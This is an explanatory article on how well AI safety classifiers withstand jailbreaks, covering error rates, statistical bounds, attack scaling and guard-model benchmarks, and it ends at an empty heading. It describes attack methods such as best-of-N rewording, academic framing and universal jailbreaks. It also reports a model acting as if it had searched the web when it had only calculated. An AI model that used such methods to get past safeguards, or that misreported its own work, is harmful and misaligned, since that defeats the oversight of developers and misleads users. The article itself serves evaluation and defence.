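# How reliably AI content classifiers hold up under attack

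## What is a content classifier, and what does it mean for one to hold under attack?

A content classifier is an automated system that reads a request to an AI model, the model's answer, or both, and decides whether to block the exchange. AI companies use classifiers to stop people from getting their language models' help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. The classifier is usually a second, smaller AI model that does only this job. Some are commercial services, such as OpenAI's moderation API and Google's Perspective API, and others are open-source models, such as Llama Guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) calls all of these "guard models".

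A classifier can be right about nearly every ordinary conversation and still fail against someone who keeps rewording a request until a version gets through. This is possible because an attacker searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong, which may be rare in ordinary conversations.

### The path of a request

The AI company Anthropic guards its Claude Fable models with a classifier. If a user asks about a virus, for example, the classifier checks the request before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the check covers everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

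If the request passes, the model (the "protected model") starts to write, and checking continues as it does. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate gets too high, the system cuts the answer off. The user may already have seen the beginning, because the system shows text as the model produces it. Some newer systems use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, because an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own.

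What happens to a blocked request depends on its subject. When Fable blocks a biology request, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Blocked requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice that the model has switched. A mistaken block does less harm this way, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. However, Opus has its own safety systems and may block the request again. If Fable blocks an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning, the request doesn't go to another model.

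A request can also pass every classifier and still be refused, because developers train the protected model itself to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate system with its own training, so a company can replace it without replacing the model. After a reported bypass led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse from outside. According to an Anthropic billing guide, both reach a programmer's software under the same "refusal" label, and a second field identifies the classifier responsible.

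An attacker normally has to beat both the model's own training and the classifier, so a test of the whole system mixes their contributions. Testing with and without the classifier separates them. In one such comparison, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model protected only by its own training, and 4.4% once the company's first-generation classifiers were added. Companies add further layers, such as restricting who may use a model and searching past usage for patterns of misuse. Combining safeguards so that one failure is not enough for an attack to succeed is called defence in depth.

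### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score that rises with the estimated chance that the exchange is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. The table below gives invented counts for a day with 100,000 exchanges.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
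|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 200 (false positives) | 99,700 | 99,900 |
| All | 290 | 99,710 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through. Here the classifier misses 10% of the harmful exchanges and blocks 0.2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 0.29% of all traffic, a share called the flag rate. Of its 100,000 decisions, 99.79% are correct.

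An operator can read the flag rate from the logs, because counting blocks doesn't require knowing which ones were right, but the logs don't identify what the classifier missed. This is one reason to fix the flag rate first and then test what the classifier catches. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did roughly this to compare designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then had people attack the systems.

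The counts also depend on what "harmful" means, which is a policy choice. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. Virology with both good and bad uses falls inside that scope, so blocking the researcher's question counts as a correct decision, though the researcher would surely call it a mistake. Two companies could therefore publish the same false-positive rate and impose quite different burdens on their users.

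Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks to catch more of the harmful ones. The margin also protects against some attacks, because a trick that gets only slightly past the boundary unlocks something in that band, which was probably harmless anyway.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Studies define "universal" differently. Sharma and colleagues require reliable success on "the vast majority" of queries, with highly detailed and specific answers, while Cunningham and colleagues refer to a majority of target queries. A report that nobody found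 a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the testers used.

Developers care most about universal jailbreaks because of the attacker they have in mind. Sharma and colleagues worry about a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a complex technical process, such as making a chemical or biological weapon. This person can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they need a method that works reliably. They also need specific, detailed help with most of the many steps, because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out a procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all these needs at once and in effect turns the guarded model into an unguarded one.

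Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks also scores each technique partly on its breadth, because a broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. OpenAI rewards the discovery of broad jailbreaks too, and its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biosafety challenge from $25,000 to $50,000.

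The argument is weaker when the attacker is an expert. A trained scientist who is stuck on one step needs one good answer, and a narrow jailbreak might provide it. The draft severity scale partly accounts for this, since reviewers may raise a rating when a single output is dangerous enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Resistance to universal jailbreaks is therefore stronger evidence about how much a novice could gain than about how much a specialist could.

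Evidence that a classifier holds under attack also applies only to the domain tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described attacking a single model on different subjects. Getting past the model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

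### Average case and worst case

Email spam filters are a familiar example of classifiers that people try to evade. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At those rates, up to roughly 10,000 unwanted messages a minute could still arrive. That is tolerable for email, but when a classifier guards against biological weapons, the most important question is whether a determined person can find a message that gets through and then send it again. A success rate averaged over all traffic doesn't measure this.

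Spam also shows why past accuracy is a poor guide to future accuracy. Early filters worked well until senders learned to disguise their messages, and each repair to the filters brought new disguises. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between the filter and the sender. Ordinary learning methods can cope with data that drifts over time, as when people start writing about new subjects. Spam changes *because of the filter*, and it moves towards whatever the filter gets wrong. In their model, changing a message from $x$ to $x'$ costs the sender $W(x,x')$, and getting it past the filter brings a gain $\Delta U$. The sender looks for the cheapest change that works and makes it if

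$$W(x,x') < \Delta U.$$

Disguising a message to evade a classifier can also make the message less effective, so a sender won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Spammers and classifier developers are still adapting to each other. Google (2023) reported that rebuilding part of Gmail's classifier to withstand manipulated text raised spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%.

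The distinction can be put exactly. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's decision on an exchange $x$, let $y$ be the correct decision, and let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary traffic. The average-case error is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,].$$

Anyone with a labelled sample of traffic can estimate this, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. Worst-case robustness concerns a different object. For a harmful request $q$, let $A(q)$ be the set of all the ways an attacker could put the request and still get a useful answer from the protected model. The classifier is robust on $q$ if

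$$f(x') = \text{block} \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(q).$$

A single exception is enough to disprove the claim that a classifier holds under attack, however rare that exception is in ordinary traffic. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding such exceptions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can use each failed attempt to choose the next.

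Many published robustness figures fall between the two. Researchers testing image classifiers often let the attacker alter each image by a small, fixed amount, take the most damaging alteration they can find for each image, and average the results. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a 90% score of this kind gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Text also has no natural equivalent of a small change to a pixel. An attacker may rewrite a request completely, so $A(q)$ is too large to list.

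A universal jailbreak is a single recipe $T$ for which $T(q)$ gets through for most requests $q$ in the domain, so the attacker has to search only once. This is a stronger condition than every harmful request having *some* wording that gets through, since each wording might need its own long search. A classifier might make a universal jailbreak very hard to find and still be beatable, slowly, one request at a time.

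### What the attacker can see and spend

An attacker with unlimited knowledge and time could probably get past any classifier now in use, so anyone who claims a classifier is robust needs to state the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues call this statement a threat model.

A taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the system's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate which changes to an input would lower its score. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes back. If that includes the score, the attacker can see whether each attempt improved on the last. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "not blocked" can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the search takes more guesswork. Gray-box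 attackers fall in between and may know, for example, the system's design but not its weights.

Anyone who downloads an open-source classifier has white-box access to it, while users of a commercial model have much less. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request to Claude returns a refusal that usually names a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, but includes no score. The user can also tell whether the block came before the answer began or partway through it. Users therefore learn a little more than whether the request was blocked, but far less than they would from a score.

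Carlini and colleagues advise against counting this secrecy as part of the defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Because designs leak, defenders should rely on keeping secret only things that are easy to replace, such as a key. A system that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand those who see less, but the reverse doesn't hold. Still, a company does face weaker attackers for as long as its weights stay private, and a black-box test gives useful evidence of how well its classifier holds up against them.

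The other half of the statement is the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computing effort alongside the attacker's knowledge and the limits on what the attacker may change. For attacks on a commercial model, the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work and the money matter too. Defenders can raise some of these requirements. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does not charge for the equivalent cybersecurity blocks. It bills only for categories where it measures few false positives, so it seldom charges someone for a harmless question.

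## How accurate must a filter be, and how could anyone show that it is?

Nearly everything people send to an AI model is harmless, so most of what even a very accurate classifier blocks is harmless too. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier misses 1% of the harmful exchanges and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. It catches 99 harmful exchanges but also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it would wrongly block about 38,000 exchanges a day, and only about one block in 385 would be correct. Both false-positive rates match figures Anthropic has reported for two generations of its classifiers.

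The first of these classifiers makes the correct decision 99.95% of the time. A classifier that blocked nothing would do better, at 99.999%, because it would make only 100 mistakes in 10 million decisions. Overall accuracy is misleading when harm is this rare, so the rates of missed harmful content and wrongly blocked harmless content need to be reported separately.

### The base-rate fallacy

Let $\pi$ be the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), $d$ the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the share of blocks that are right:

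$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{blocked}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the example $\pi$ is 0.00001, so most blocks are false positives. Catching every harmful exchange instead of 99% of them would raise the share of correct blocks only from 1.94% to 1.96%. To make half the blocks correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate fiftyfold, from 0.05% to about one in 100,000.

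People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge results like these, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. In the paper's example, a small installation logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion but gives a false alarm on one record in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. At one false alarm in 100,000 records, the share rises to 66%, or 58% if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system far more than misses do.

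Axelsson worried that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them all. A content classifier blocks automatically, so its mistakes affect users instead. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who has ten ordinary exchanges a day would be wrongly blocked about every 200 days, and at 0.38% about every 26 days. These are averages, and a biologist would probably be blocked far more often. Many services could accept these rates. The low share of correct blocks matters more if a block leads to a harsher consequence, such as a suspended account or an investigation, because investigators would have to open more than fifty cases to find one real one.

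The same arithmetic makes the allowed traffic look very safe. In the example, only one allowed exchange in 10 million is harmful. But without any classifier the figure would be one in 100,000, so a company whose classifier caught nothing could still truthfully say that 99.999% of the exchanges it allows are harmless.

### Moving the threshold

A simple model can roughly estimate how much lowering the threshold to reduce misses increases false positives. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges follow two bell curves of the same width, with the harmful curve centred at a higher score. Error rates of 1% and 0.05% put the two centres about 5.6 standard deviations apart. In each row of the table below, the threshold is lowered enough to cut the miss rate by another factor of ten.

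| Miss rate | Harmful exchanges let through | False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Extra wrong blocks for each extra harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 a day | 0.05% | 5,000 | – |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 days | 0.58% | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 days | 2.9% | 290,000 | 2.6 million |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1,000 days | 8.8% | 880,000 | 66 million |

Real scores won't follow bell curves this neatly, so the exact numbers mean little. But the number of false alarms for each extra harmful exchange caught rises for two reasons that don't depend on the exact curves. Each step catches only a tenth as many extra harmful exchanges as the one before, and it moves the threshold further into the bulk of ordinary traffic.

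A better classifier separates the scores of harmful and harmless content more widely, which can reduce both misses and false alarms. Further improvement gets harder as the classifier gets better, partly because developers have fewer failures to learn from. To collect 100 misses, they need about 10,000 harmful test cases when the miss rate is 1%, and about a million when it is 0.01%. The remaining misses are also likely to be odd or ambiguous cases, where even careful people disagree about the right answer.

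### Showing that an error rate is small

Suppose a developer runs $n$ randomly chosen harmful test cases and the classifier catches them all. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If a filter's true miss rate is $p$, the chance of finding no misses in $n$ independent tests falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. Finding no misses therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate above about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events doesn't show that a drug is safe, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them.

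By this rule, 300 harmful test cases with no misses show a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 show one below 0.1%. Showing that a classifier misses fewer than one harmful exchange in a million takes about 3 million harmful test cases with no misses, or about 4.7 million with one miss. Common test sets are far smaller. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Catching all 313 would show only that a classifier misses less than about 1% of requests like these.

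Measuring a small failure rate takes even more cases than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about 10 million runs.

The false positive rate is much easier to bound than the miss rate, because a company has plenty of harmless traffic but few harmful examples. At 100 harmful requests a day, the service in the example would need 82 years to receive 3 million, and someone would still have to pick them out. Developers therefore write test cases or generate them with another model, and the rule of three then applies only to cases from that source. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and 3 million rewordings of the same 300 requests provide much less information than 3 million separate requests.

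OpenAI's researchers faced these limits in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which tried to predict how often new models would misbehave. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the results. After GPT-5.4's release, they checked about 700,000 responses from real use for new kinds of misbehaviour. Under the rule of three, a sample this size would rule out anything more common than about 0.0004%. Their own limit was about 0.003%, seven times higher, because they counted on their audit to notice a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown problems at once.

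Their largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the live product. Sample size had little to do with it, so the rule of three does not protect against this kind of error.

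### When the labels are wrong

Labeling errors limit how low an error rate a test can show, because every measured rate depends on a person or model having decided correctly which exchanges are harmful. If one in 1,000 of the "harmful" test cases is really harmless, a perfect classifier will appear to miss 0.1% of them. Until someone corrects the labels, the test can't distinguish that classifier from one that misses ten times as many harmful exchanges as the developer hoped.

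Checking the apparent misses by hand lowers the floor. In a test with 3 million cases and that rate of bad labels, reviewers would have about 3,000 to read, which is feasible. It is harder to correct the opposite mistake, where a labeller marks a harmful exchange as harmless. That exchange never enters the set of harmful test cases, so nobody finds out whether the classifier would have missed it. The classifier may well miss the same exchanges as the labeller, especially if both are language models with similar training, and the test would then leave out some of the cases that matter most.

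Searching the allowed traffic for misses runs into the base-rate problem again. The classifier in the opening example lets through one harmful exchange among nearly 10 million harmless ones. A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless exchanges as harmful would produce about 1,000 false reports for that one miss.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates without millions of tests. Most of this work is on language models rather than classifiers, but the statistical problem is the same.

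One approach extrapolates from the worst cases in a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model refuses today may have a 1% or a 0.001% chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A test that records only "refused" or "answered" throws this information away. They measure the probability $p$ for every request in the sample and convert it to a score,

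$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like the highest flood in a century, suggests that the top of this distribution often has a simple shape. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\log\tfrac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 requests, for example, they can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be.

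To test their forecasting method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough that the average error was a factor of about 50. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. The forecasts never covered more than 1,000 times as many requests as the sample. The researchers also assumed that future requests would come from the same source as the sample, and they didn't test adversaries who adapt to the model.

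Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They asked how often a small language model would produce a particular token when its input came from a precisely defined random source. To find the true probabilities, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

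Their more successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different source $q$ where failures are common and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\right].$$

If $q$ produces some failing input 1,000 times as often as the original source $p$, each occurrence is weighted by 1/1,000. The method's weakness is that it must find failures before it can count them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

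They therefore also tried a method that needs no examples of failure. They recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and they counted how many would produce the rare token. The method beat plain random sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

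Later work has made that ranking less certain. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, and Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and added their own method, which approaches the rare event in stages. Their method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older activation method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The second standard seems right for a safety audit, where the worst error is an estimate of zero for a failure that does happen.

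Searching in stages can make very rare cases practical to find. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the previous stage's cases and generates new ones like them, six stages reach cases as rare as one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach on commercial models that they could query but not inspect, with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured runaway and repetitive answers rather than dangerous ones. Their prompts came from an artificial random source, and they caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

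Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling directly to harmful answers. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more readily, sampled from the copy, and reweighted the results. This method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

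A classifier might be easier to study this way than a language model, because its score shows how close each caught exchange came to getting through. A staged search could move towards lower scores, but each stage would need a check that the exchange was still harmful, and mistakes in that check would bring back the problem of bad labels.

### Two layers

Another way to reach a very low miss rate is to combine two ordinary classifiers and block whatever either one flags. Suppose the first misses 10% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. If the second classifier misses only exchanges that the first one also misses, the combined miss rate is 5%, and the first classifier adds nothing. The service with 100 harmful exchanges a day would let through one every two days in the first case and five every day in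 the second.

A little correlation does a lot of damage. For miss rates $a$ and $b$ with correlation $\rho$ between the errors, the share that both miss is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If one classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges and another misses 5%, together they miss 0.5% when their errors are independent, but about 1.15% when their errors have a correlation of only 0.1. Combining classifiers also increases false positives. Two independent classifiers that each wrongly block 0.05% of harmless exchanges will together block almost 0.1%.

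Kim and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect correlated errors. They had language models solve school mathematics problems built from templates, with the names and numbers changed each time. The errors clustered: on one template, 82% of the mistakes by the open model gpt-oss-20b came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. Because of this clustering, the researchers could also estimate failure rates with fewer runs, up to 156 times fewer in the best case, though most of the savings were far smaller. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the majority answer removed random errors but not systematic ones. Those repeated answers came from a single model, so two classifiers with different designs and training data should share fewer systematic errors. Developers have to measure how many they share by running both on the same harmful test cases.

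Layering classifiers doesn't get around the rule of three either. With 3,000 test cases, one can show that each of two classifiers misses fewer than one in 1,000, but multiplying those rates to claim one in a million assumes that the misses are independent. Checking independence at that level would mean looking for exchanges that both classifiers miss, which again takes about 3 million cases.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

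All of these estimates describe inputs from a particular source. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs very rare in training can become much more common when an adversary chooses them. Suppose the classifier fails on a share $p$ of inputs from the test source, and the attacker sends no input more than $c$ times as often as that source would. The attacker's success rate is then at most $cp$. If 3 million tests without a failure have put $p$ below one in a million, an attacker with $c = 10{,}000$ succeeds less than 1% of the time.

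But $c$ can be much larger. An attacker who finds one wording that works can send it every time. If the test source would have produced that wording once in a billion inputs, $c$ is a billion, and the limit $cp$ is far above 100%.

Attackers can exploit the differences Angell and colleagues found between wordings by searching for one that works, and even an attack that usually fails can succeed if it is repeated. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a way to use a small number of attempts to predict how well an attack will do over many, and reports that an attack that looks weaker on the first try can overtake a stronger one as attempts add up. But each prediction applies only to an attack the tester already has, so it can't set an upper limit on how often an untried attack would succeed.

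## Why do filters that pass their tests fail against attackers?

By the rule of three, a classifier that catches all of 3,000 test attacks could still miss about one attack in 1,000. An attacker can also make 3,000 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is 0.1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 700 attempts and a 95% chance after 3,000. Ruling out a weakness with 95% confidence therefore takes as many clean tests as an attacker would need attempts to find it 95% of the time.

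### Repeated attempts

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker has to change the wording to get a different score. Some requests are also much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of all harmful requests have a 0.2% chance of getting through per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 0.1%, but after 3,000 attempts at each request, just under half of the requests get through instead of 95%. The attacker may also do better on later attempts by learning from failures.

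*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts. The attack made small random changes to each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, until a version produced a harmful answer or the attack reached 10,000 versions. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time, while the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The tests mainly measured the models' own training, and the researchers switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models. The results are therefore better evidence of how repeated attempts help an attacker than of how a classifier would perform.

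If all the requests had been equally hard, 41% success after 100 attempts would have become 99.5% after 1,000. The real growth was much slower. It roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}_N) \approx aN^{-b},$$

where $\text{ASR}_N$ is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The two Sonnet figures imply that $b$ is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve the left-hand side. If the pattern continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the final success rates, and their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

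The power law comes from averaging over easy and hard requests, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. But the easy requests soon succeed, and the average then depends on the very hard ones that remain. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ when the density of requests with a small success chance $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$, and that under mild conditions no other pattern near zero produces a power law. When $b$ is below 1, this density rises as $p$ approaches zero, so there are many very hard requests. One Llama model didn't fit the power law because every request succeeded within the available attempts, leaving no group of very hard ones.

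Later papers disagree about whether the power law holds exactly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that it does for large numbers of attempts, and its forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested small open models with up to 10,000 attempts and found that the exponent changes as attempts accumulate. In Biroli's mathematical model the exponent slowly rises, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would underestimate a very persistent attacker's success rate. The 2024 forecasts did tend to be too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Most of Biroli's attacks altered the numbers that represent the text inside the language model, which requires white-box access, but a check that changed the text itself supported the same general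 mathematical model.

When Hughes and colleagues re-sent prompts that had worked, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A wording that gets past a classifier is more useful to an attacker, because it usually keeps working until the developer changes the classifier.

### Attacks missing from the test

Developers often test classifiers on attacks that others have already published. These tests measure how well a classifier recognises known attacks, and the scores may be too high if its training data included the same prompts.

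*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a request as academic research or company business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

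These two figures aren't directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while nearly all the new ones counted as harmful. A guard that blocks almost nothing would therefore score fairly well on the first set and badly on the second. The last two columns below show estimates, based on Young's totals, of how many harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges allow for ten harmless prompts among the new ones.

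| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's apparent fall mostly disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful public prompts to begin with. The other three guards caught far fewer of the new prompts than of the public ones, though some of these misses may be disputed labels. For example, one new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), which most people would probably consider harmless. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may lean towards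 styles expected to succeed, and gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points for them.

Young couldn't tell whether the guards had memorised public prompts or failed to generalise, because the guards' training data isn't fully known. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a restricted set of examples. They tested the monitors on seven sets of model misbehaviour unlike the training examples, and found that guard models often failed to generalise. Their benchmark covers a broader range of AI misbehaviour than jailbreaks, but it rules out memorised test questions as the explanation.

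Overlap between training and test data doesn't always change a filter's score much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found test items in its guard's training data and removed the whole affected category from the test. The guard had caught 99.6% of attacks in that category, but removing it only lowered the overall score from 80.6% to 78.4%. The paper still warns against treating the guard's 99.9% score on another contaminated test as independent evidence that it generalises.

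Guards can also overfit to rules. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma read a written policy along with each prompt, so in principle an operator can change the rules without retraining the guard. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (2026) found that these guards had overfitted to their training policies and adapted poorly to new ones. When the researchers varied the policies during training, a guard with one billion parameters did at least as well on unfamiliar policies as existing guards with eight billion.

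A low score on a new test may instead reflect a different definition of harm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 prompts. Qwen Guard caught 84.0% of the unsafe prompts, Llama Guard 33.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B 24.9%. But most of the labels came from an automatic toxicity score and covered things like profanity, which many companies allow. gpt-oss-safeguard labels content according to whatever policy the operator provides (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025), so its score depends partly on how well that policy matches the toxicity labels. Qwen Guard's lead also depended on counting its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. Otherwise, it would have caught 46.8%.

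One overall score is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will handle an unfamiliar attack. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers also report how consistent the results are when the same request is reworded, and how much worse they are on new kinds of attack.

### Content the classifier can't interpret

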